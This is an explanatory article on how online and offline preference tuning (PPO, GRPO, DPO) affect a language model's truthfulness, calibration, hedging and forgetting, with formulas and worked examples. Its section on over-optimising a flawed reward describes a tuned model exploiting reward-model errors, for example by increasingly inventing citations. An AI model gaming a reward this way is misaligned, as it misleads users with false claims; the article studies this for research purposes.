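# How online and offline preference tuning change a language model's truthfulness, calibration, hedging and capabilities

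## What are online and offline preference tuning, and how is honesty measured?

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a large language model to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model gains a lot of knowledge and skill this way, but it doesn't reliably answer what people ask, so developers train it further. In preference tuning, one of the methods they use, people compare answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they rate higher. Often a second model, trained to predict those ratings, rates the answers instead.

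Developers can tune a model offline, on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, or online, on answers the model has just written during training. When the reward is for helpfulness alone, does that choice change how truthful the model is, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how readily it hedges, and how well it does at tasks like mathematics? How much of any difference comes from the online sampling, and how much from the reward, the data, the starting model or the test?

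### From example answers to a reward model

The best-known version of the full recipe produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model learns to reproduce good example answers, in this case for about 13,000 prompts. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the literature calls a model in this role a "policy"). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

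$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

SFT adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the example answers. Preference tuning usually starts from the resulting model.

Judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than good written examples, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so the next stage is to collect comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the answer that a labeler preferred, $y_w$ (for "win"), and the answer that lost, $y_l$. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once, which gave up to 36 pairs per ranking.

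The reward model then learns to predict the winners. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its own parameters. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gap between two rewards matters:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

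The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset of pairs, $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The formula has no term for factual accuracy, so truth affects the reward only as far as labelers notice it and care about it. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Below, "helpfulness reward" means a reward for overall quality with no separate check of facts. This reward is also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another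 about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons they were trained on about 72% of the time.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can start. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, and the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

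In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts. The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being trained writes the answers, which makes the method online. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the tuned model's own answers. The strength $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the tuned model is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the penalty reduces that answer's reward by $\beta\log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$.

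At each step, the model draws a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the score. PPO then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the result is above an estimate of its expected value, and less likely if it is below. PPO also clips each update so that one batch can't change the model very much. A reward model is only accurate on the kind of answer it was trained on, so without the KL penalty the tuned model can drift toward answers that score well for bad reasons, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

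(The final InstructGPT models had one more ingredient, a term that kept raising the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to repair losses on public benchmarks. So even the standard example of PPO isn't PPO alone.)

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces PPO's estimate with a comparison among $N$ answers that the model writes to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and +3. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of GRPO.

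Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same KL-penalised objective, rewrite the reward in terms of the model that would maximise it, and arrive at a loss that needs only preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

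This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $h_\theta$, which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model. Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both values of $h_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term in the inner brackets becomes $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)\approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

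### Three choices inside "online" and "offline"

DPO can train a model without having it generate any answers, which PPO and GRPO can't do. This is probably why people so often say "offline" when they mean DPO and "online" when they mean PPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes online learning as training on samples from the current model, whereas DPO uses only fixed samples from the reference model. This is fine as shorthand, but it combines at least three decisions that a developer can make separately.

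The responses used in preference tuning may come from people, from other models, or from the model under training. A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the model under training, in its current or very recent state. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides the field mainly by where the responses come from. It treats this as separate from the offline/online distinction in reinforcement learning, which concerns whether the data stay fixed.

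A fixed dataset can still consist of the model's own answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise between online and offline tuning that takes little compute. The developer has the model write a batch of answers before DPO starts, then trains on that fixed batch. As training changes the model, those answers become less representative of what it would write. The original DPO recipe is close to this, since Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model write both answers in each pair. They also note that in practice people would like to reuse public preference datasets, where another model may well have written the answers.

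Tuning can be online to different degrees, depending on how often the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated. Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of training updates between refreshes of that copy. Tuning is fully online at $s=1$, where the newest model writes every answer, and offline at $s=\infty$, where the starting model writes them all. They also tested values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. Iterative DPO, which repeats a cycle of writing answers, scoring them and training on them, corresponds to a larger $s$. Their offline baseline is DPO on the starting model's own answers, not on a downloaded dataset.

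The scorer can be a person, a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a program that checks a mathematical result against the known answer. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for everyday requests and a checking program for mathematics, with the same algorithms in both cases. Online tuning can therefore reward either helpfulness or correctness, and it doesn't require people to judge the new answers. In the InstructGPT work, most of the human comparisons were of the supervised models' answers, and the reward model extrapolated from those.

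| Method | Who wrote the responses | Refreshed during training? | What typically scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot DPO on another model's answers | Other models, sometimes people | No | People or a judge model, once, beforehand |
| One-shot DPO on the model's own answers | The starting model | No | People, a reward model or a checker, once, beforehand |
| Iterative DPO | The model as it stood before each round | Once per round | A reward model, judge or checker, each round |
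| PPO | The current or very recent model | Every update or every few | A reward model or a checker, throughout |
| GRPO | The current model | Usually every update | A reward model or a checker, throughout |

A study that sets the first row against the fourth changes the authorship and the refreshing together, and quite possibly the scorer as well.

### Measuring truthfulness

A model is honest, in the strict sense, if what it asserts matches what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear way to measure that, because nobody can read a model's beliefs directly from its network, so they instead measured truthfulness, which is whether its statements about the world are true. The measures below all make a similar substitution.

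TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. In the generation version of the test, the model writes a sentence, and a human or a model trained to imitate human judgements rates whether it is truthful. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore score 100%, so they also rate informativeness. Their best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers to 58% of questions and answers that were both truthful and informative to 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for humans.

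In the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the model doesn't write an answer. The original score is the true answers' share of the total probability the model assigns to the reference answers. In a variant named MC1, only one option is correct, and the model is scored on whether it gives that option the highest probability. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's team, it has become common to show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which allows it to use test-taking tricks. The team now recommends a version with two options. The main limitation for comparing tuned models is that the multiple-choice form can't measure hedging, and it can't measure abstention unless someone adds an "I don't know" option. Two papers that both report TruthfulQA scores may therefore have measured rather different behaviour.

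Long answers need another approach, since one paragraph can hold thirty claims, some true and some false. FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), works in two steps. A person or a model first breaks the answer into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and then checks each of them against a reference source. In the original work the answers were biographies and the source was Wikipedia. With $\mathcal{A}_y$ as the list of atomic facts in answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ as the source, the score of one answer is

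$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. Every fact has equal weight, a simplification that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps.

The score measures precision and ignores coverage. A biography with 15 supported facts out of 20 gets 75%, while one with only five facts, all supported, gets 100%. The score also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. If each refusal had counted as zero, the scores would have been 50.0% and 42.3%, so about half of ChatGPT's lead comes from excluding refusals.

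### Wrong answers and missing answers

"Hallucination rate" has no single meaning. Ouyang and colleagues used it for tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the input, and reported 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3. For factual questions the cleanest definitions start from counts. Of $N$ questions, let a model get $C$ right and $W$ wrong, and abstain on $A$. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses

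$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{N},\quad \text{abstention rate}=\frac{A}{N},\quad \text{answered accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+W},\quad \text{coverage}=\frac{C+W}{N}$$

*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses to answer 10, its hallucination rate is 30% by the first definition and 75% by the second, and a third of the answers it gives are wrong.

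Any of these numbers should be reported with the abstention rate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that matched the reference description 38.80% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%. The remaining responses were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma. By this measure, the two models knew equally much, but Llama declined to guess more often.

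Whether a model scores better by declining to answer depends on the grading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who built the short-question test SimpleQA, describe a fix in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, where a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-k$. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 90% for $k=9$.

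### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of a hundred answers given with 80% confidence, a calibrated model gets eighty right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

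$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that set, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.1. It gives the other five with 60% confidence and gets two right, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.15$.

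Now suppose a second model gets the same six right but gives 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. This is why careful studies also report a ranking measure such as AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model scores 0.71 and the second 0.50, which is no better than chance. Papers also define ECE differently, so their numbers often can't be compared directly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with squared gaps, which would change the first model's ECE from 0.15 to 0.025.

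A researcher can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer returns (Wei and colleagues asked 100 times), or by asking the model for a percentage, which is called stated confidence. These methods can give very different results. In one condition of *Not One Belief* (2026), where the experiment tried to persuade the model between two turns of a conversation, the calibration of stated confidence improved (ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38) while the calibration of answer probabilities worsened (ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.41).

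Abstentions also complicate the measurement of calibration. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that models across families state high confidence in wrong answers but close to zero confidence when they say they don't know. If a study counts abstentions as incorrect, they fall in the lowest confidence bin with almost no gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model can improve its ECE just by abstaining more.

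### Hedging

Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty while still giving an answer, whereas abstention gives no answer. A crude way to measure hedging is to count words and phrases such as "probably", "might" and "I think", per answer or per hundred words. Such a count is quick and easy to repeat, but it doesn't distinguish a well-placed doubt from a blanket disclaimer. More hedging isn't automatically better, and Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes. Tian and colleagues have the model choose from a fixed list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They then turn each phrase into a probability, using either a survey of 123 people or the phrase's actual accuracy on held-out questions, which makes it possible to test whether the hedges are accurate.

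A grader may also give no credit for hedging. SimpleQA counts an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged.

Truthfulness, hedging and calibration can change independently, as in this invented example. Asked when the bridge in the fictional town of Arlow opened, a starting model replies, "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not certain," and states 50% confidence. It answers a hundred such questions in the same style and gets 50 right. After tuning, it replies, "It opened in 1932," states 95% confidence, and gets 60 of the hundred right. Its truthfulness has risen by ten percentage points, its hedges are gone, and its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.35. If the tuned model had kept "I think" in every reply but still stated 95% confidence, the hedge count would have stayed about the same and the calibration would have been just as bad.

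## Why would it matter who wrote the training responses?

On paper, it shouldn't matter much. PPO, GRPO and DPO all start from the same KL-penalised objective, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The short proof, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use for a different purpose, rewrites the objective for a given prompt as

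$$J(\theta)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Training can't change the second term. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

### What the shared optimum does to hedging

Suppose a starting model hedges in 30% of its answers to a question, and the reward model scores hedged answers 1 point lower than the others. The odds of hedging start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and tuning to the optimum multiplies them by $e^{-1/\beta}$. At β = 2 that factor is 0.61, so the tuned model hedges about 21% of the time. At β = 0.5 the factor is 0.14, and hedging falls to about 5%.

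Developers often use a much smaller β. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1 the same one-point gap leaves about two hedged answers in 100,000, and even a gap of a tenth of a point cuts hedging from 30% to 14%. (Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.)

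DPO comes from solving this formula for the reward. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the loss in the previous section. With unlimited data covering every possible answer, DPO therefore ends up at the same $\pi^*$ as PPO, no matter who wrote the training answers. In that idealized case, online and offline tuning with the same reward and the same β would remove the same hedges, and any loss of honesty would come from the reward.

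Iterative DPO can break this equivalence when each round's finished model becomes the reference for the next, as some developers choose to do. Kim and colleagues show that the reward then compounds, so that after $K$ rounds the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(Kr/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference. In the hedging example at β = 2, 21% of answers are hedged after one round, 9% after three and 0.3% after ten. Kim and colleagues saw a mild version of this in practice with REBEL, a method that fits reward differences directly and updates its reference each round. Its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the compounding kept improving, to 44.1%.

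### Answers that the data leave out

The equivalence also holds only if the data cover the answers the model can give. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, note that the theory behind offline methods commonly assumes such coverage without stating it. A real preference dataset has perhaps two answers per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

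Take a starting model that gives a confident correct answer 35% of the time, a confident wrong answer 35% of the time and a hedged answer 30% of the time. The fixed dataset contains only the two confident answers. The DPO loss depends on how the ratio between them changes, so the following three tuned models have exactly the same loss:

| Tuned model | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Hedged |
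|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| C | 15% | 5% | 80% |

In each of these models, the correct answer is three times as likely as the wrong one. The reference model in the DPO loss doesn't determine which of them training produces, because the loss uses both the reference model's and the trained model's probabilities only for answers in the dataset. The result depends on how the network generalises. Raising the probability of sentences that open with a flat assertion will probably lower the probability of "I think", but the data don't require it.

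An online method gets a direct signal about hedging. The model writes the hedged answer about three times in ten, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the probability of that answer. The score can still be misleading because, as Tang and colleagues stress, the reward model usually learns from the same fixed comparisons that an offline method would use. If those comparisons contain no hedges, the reward model must extrapolate to score one, and training passes any bias against hedging (which researchers have measured in reward models) to the tuned model. So online tuning should change hedging in the direction of the reward model's bias, while offline tuning on unhedged data should change it as a side effect, in a direction that is hard to predict.

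Coverage is the technical term for how well the data represent the answers that matter. A rough measure divides how often the ideal tuned model would give an answer by how often the model writing the data gives it. A large ratio means poor coverage. If the ideal model would give an answer half the time and the model writing the data gives it once in a thousand tries, the ratio is 500, and a developer would need about a thousand samples to see the answer once. Kim and colleagues use a refined version, $C$, which compares how much the answers' features vary under the two models and can be much smaller than the simple ratio.

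They prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from $n$ pairs written by the starting model. In the worst case its error is at least of the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, so reaching an error of ε takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO can do better:

1. The first batch, of roughly $C$ pairs, moves the model somewhat closer to the ideal one.
2. The improved model writes the next batch, and its answers cover the ideal model's answers better.
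3. That batch is therefore more informative, and each round shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor until the batch size becomes the limit.

Online training needs about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in total, whichever is larger, where $R$ bounds how far the ideal model can be from the starting one. If $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 5 and ε = 0.1, online training needs about 39,000 pairs and offline training about a million, ignoring constants. Both methods need about 10,000 pairs before they learn much.

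The proof assumes that the model is simplified, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and that every round has fresh, correct labels. Kim and colleagues also trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts. One copy trained for five rounds, with fresh answers in each, and the other made five passes over the first round's answers. The first kept improving, while the second levelled off early and then got worse.

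Coverage speeds up changes in honesty in whichever direction the labels favour. Online tuning should reach true answers with less data if the labels favour them, but it should also remove admissions of doubt sooner if the labels penalise them. Kim and colleagues note that with imperfect labels the model converges to the labeler's preferences.

### The gap at equal KL distance

Tang and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether online sampling itself makes a difference. They took four public preference datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a set of side-by-side chatbot comparisons) and relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They treated this "golden" model's judgments as the truth. The offline method trained directly on its labels. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which judged new answers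 generated during training.

Both methods used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two answers toward a fixed target, and differed only in where the answers came from. Tang and colleagues used the golden model to measure each tuned model's win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. They plotted win rate against KL distance from the starting model, because a method can look better just by having moved further from it. They also gave the offline side an advantage by trying several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it, but only one configuration for the online side.

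Online tuning generally won at the same KL distance, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The margin was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. They then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on everything an online run had generated, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
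| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online model | Win rates stayed low, only slightly above the starting model |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy on the fixed pairs with win rate | Offline models ranked 60–70% of pairs correctly and online models just under 50%, yet the online models wrote better answers |
| A loss that contrasts two answers is at fault | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
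| The models are too small | Increase the tuned model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The first row is the most surprising. The shuffled dataset has the same prompts, answers and labels as the online run, and replaying it in the original order would reproduce that run exactly. Only heavy shuffling made the results worse. It seems to matter that the model trains on answers close to those it would write at that moment. Kim and colleagues' theory can't explain this, because it assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round, and the order of the examples doesn't affect where that minimum is. Online tuning probably has two separate advantages, one from more informative data and one from how gradient training works.

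Tang and colleagues don't completely rule out the variety explanation, though. With SFT on the better answer, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. With larger models, the same data also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks.

They next asked what would make a fixed dataset better. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked clearly better than pairs from two later stages of an online run, even though the later answers were better. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports a small effect in the same direction. Joint DPO training on seven languages raised a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model's average benchmark score by about 0.4 points when it used the model's own answers and 0.2 points when it used those of a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was also weaker, so the difference may reflect the quality of the answers as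 well as which model wrote them.

None of these experiments measured honesty, and Tang and colleagues judged responses only with a preference model. But if offline tuning gains less reward for the same KL distance, as their result suggests, then more of the changes it makes to the model don't raise the reward. Those changes could make the model more or less truthful, or make it hedge more or less.

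### Where the lost probability goes

DPO often makes even the preferred answers less likely. The loss only requires that the preferred answer become more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen while both become less likely.

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 20%, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 10, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, so training is succeeding as measured by the loss. But the two answers together have lost 29 percentage points of probability, which must go to answers outside the pair that nobody has rated.

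Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain why training tends to go this way. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The derivatives of the DPO loss have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the preferred answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 2%, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability. As that probability, $\pi^-$, approaches zero, the loss's derivative with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred answer approaches zero, so training turns into suppressing rejected answers. Two answers to the same prompt usually share many words and patterns, so suppressing the rejected one also makes the preferred one less likely.

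That last step matters because the derivatives alone don't prove the point. Training changes a network's log-probabilities through its parameters, and the loss's gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. The preferred answer's probability falls only because the network can't change the two independently.

Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred answers first gained probability, then lost it to the two unseen answers. When the preferred and rejected answers both started out likely, as they would if the model had written them, the effect was mild and the best answer peaked at about 60%. They attribute the milder effect to likely rejected answers taking longer to fall to near-zero probability, where the shift to unseen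 answers begins.

Tang and colleagues saw the same thing in real language models. The probability of the datasets' preferred answers fell in every kind of run, and it fell most in the offline ones. A fall in an online run is less worrying, since the model may be moving from the dataset's good answers to better ones of its own. Online tuning also has a built-in correction. If probability drifts to a strange answer, the model soon writes that answer, and the reward model scores it. Offline training never checks. (They add that the size of the fall depends on the dataset, and that other researchers have reported milder cases.)

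On factual questions, this mechanism could cause offline DPO to lower the probability of a correct answer that labelers preferred and raise the probability of an answer that nobody rated. The unrated answer might be an invented fact, a hedge or a refusal, so the mechanism implies less control over the model's answers rather than a particular kind of error. Separately, answers by another author may contain facts the model never learned, and training on them can also lead it to make false claims.

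### Over-optimising a flawed reward

The mechanisms so far mostly favour online tuning. This one can turn its efficiency into a disadvantage.

As the tuned model moves further from the starting model, more of any extra score comes from the reward model's mistakes, which is one reason for the KL penalty. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the true win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew, in both online and offline tuning. In online tuning, part of the reason was that the preference model became less accurate on new answers as the tuned model moved away from the data the preference model had learned from. In offline tuning, the flawed measure is the loss on a fixed set of pairs, which a model can keep reducing after its answers have stopped improving.

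The optimum formula illustrates how strong this effect can be. If a starting model adds an invented citation to 1% of its answers, and the reward model wrongly scores those answers 3 points higher, then at the optimum 17% of answers contain an invented citation when β = 1, and 80% do when β = 0.5.

In online tuning, if the model writes eight answers to each prompt, about 8% of prompts will produce at least one invented citation, which gets a high score and becomes more common in the next batch. With offline DPO, the model learns to invent citations only if they appear in the dataset and the labeler preferred them, or by accident through generalisation. It can still learn a labeler's bias from the existing pairs, but its new answers don't reinforce that bias.

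Zhang and colleagues think such a feedback loop explains their result, which goes against Tang and colleagues' finding. On Danish tasks, offline DPO raised their model's score by about 0.6 points and held it there, while with online DPO and the same reward model, the score stayed within 0.2 points of where it began. They didn't test the explanation separately, and their online run had 16 answers per prompt, compared with 64 in the offline data. They call the comparison suggestive, which seems right because it covers one language and the differences are small.

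The effect on honesty therefore depends on which mistakes the reward model makes. If it scores confident detail too highly, longer or less constrained training should produce more confident false claims, and online tuning should produce them more reliably than offline tuning. A reward model that scores caution too highly would lead the tuned model to hedge everything.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

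A model may already be fairly truthful and well calibrated before preference tuning. Training it on something else can damage these abilities, as it can damage any skill. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Two papers from 2025 found that training a model on its own answers causes much less forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies by SFT, using correct answers from stronger models for the first two tasks. They trained others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and six older benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. As the new skill improved, the average score on the older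 benchmarks fell with SFT but barely changed with GRPO.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods. One reinforced only the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other was SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, trained on good and bad answers from other models, and it behaved like SFT. This comparison is the part of the study closest to the online-offline question, and it suggests that GRPO and SFT behave differently because of who wrote the training answers.

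Their explanation is that many different models can solve a new task equally well, and on-policy training tends to find the one closest to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and plainly 20% of the time, correctly with a hedge 20% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers among the model's own samples, half of the resulting answers are plain and half are hedged. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the start (0.92, against 1.61 for one that is always plain). SFT on someone else's plain answers would push the model toward the always-plain distribution. The rewarded behaviour changes in both cases, but only with on-policy training is there reason to expect the balance between equally rewarded answers to stay the same.

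They also proposed that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting whatever the training method. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in their language models. In the toy task, SFT on labels designed to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So training on a model's own answers is an easy way to keep it close to the starting model, but other training data can do the same.

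Chen and colleagues reached the same main conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and again with a reward for correctness. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow precise instructions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on that task by 25.2 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 27.8. With GRPO, the gain was 18.4 points and the average loss on other tasks was 3.4. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most settings.

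Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while SFT on answers the model generated anew at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. By analogy, one-shot DPO on the model's own answers might get only part of the benefit, and iterative DPO most of it, though they didn't test DPO.

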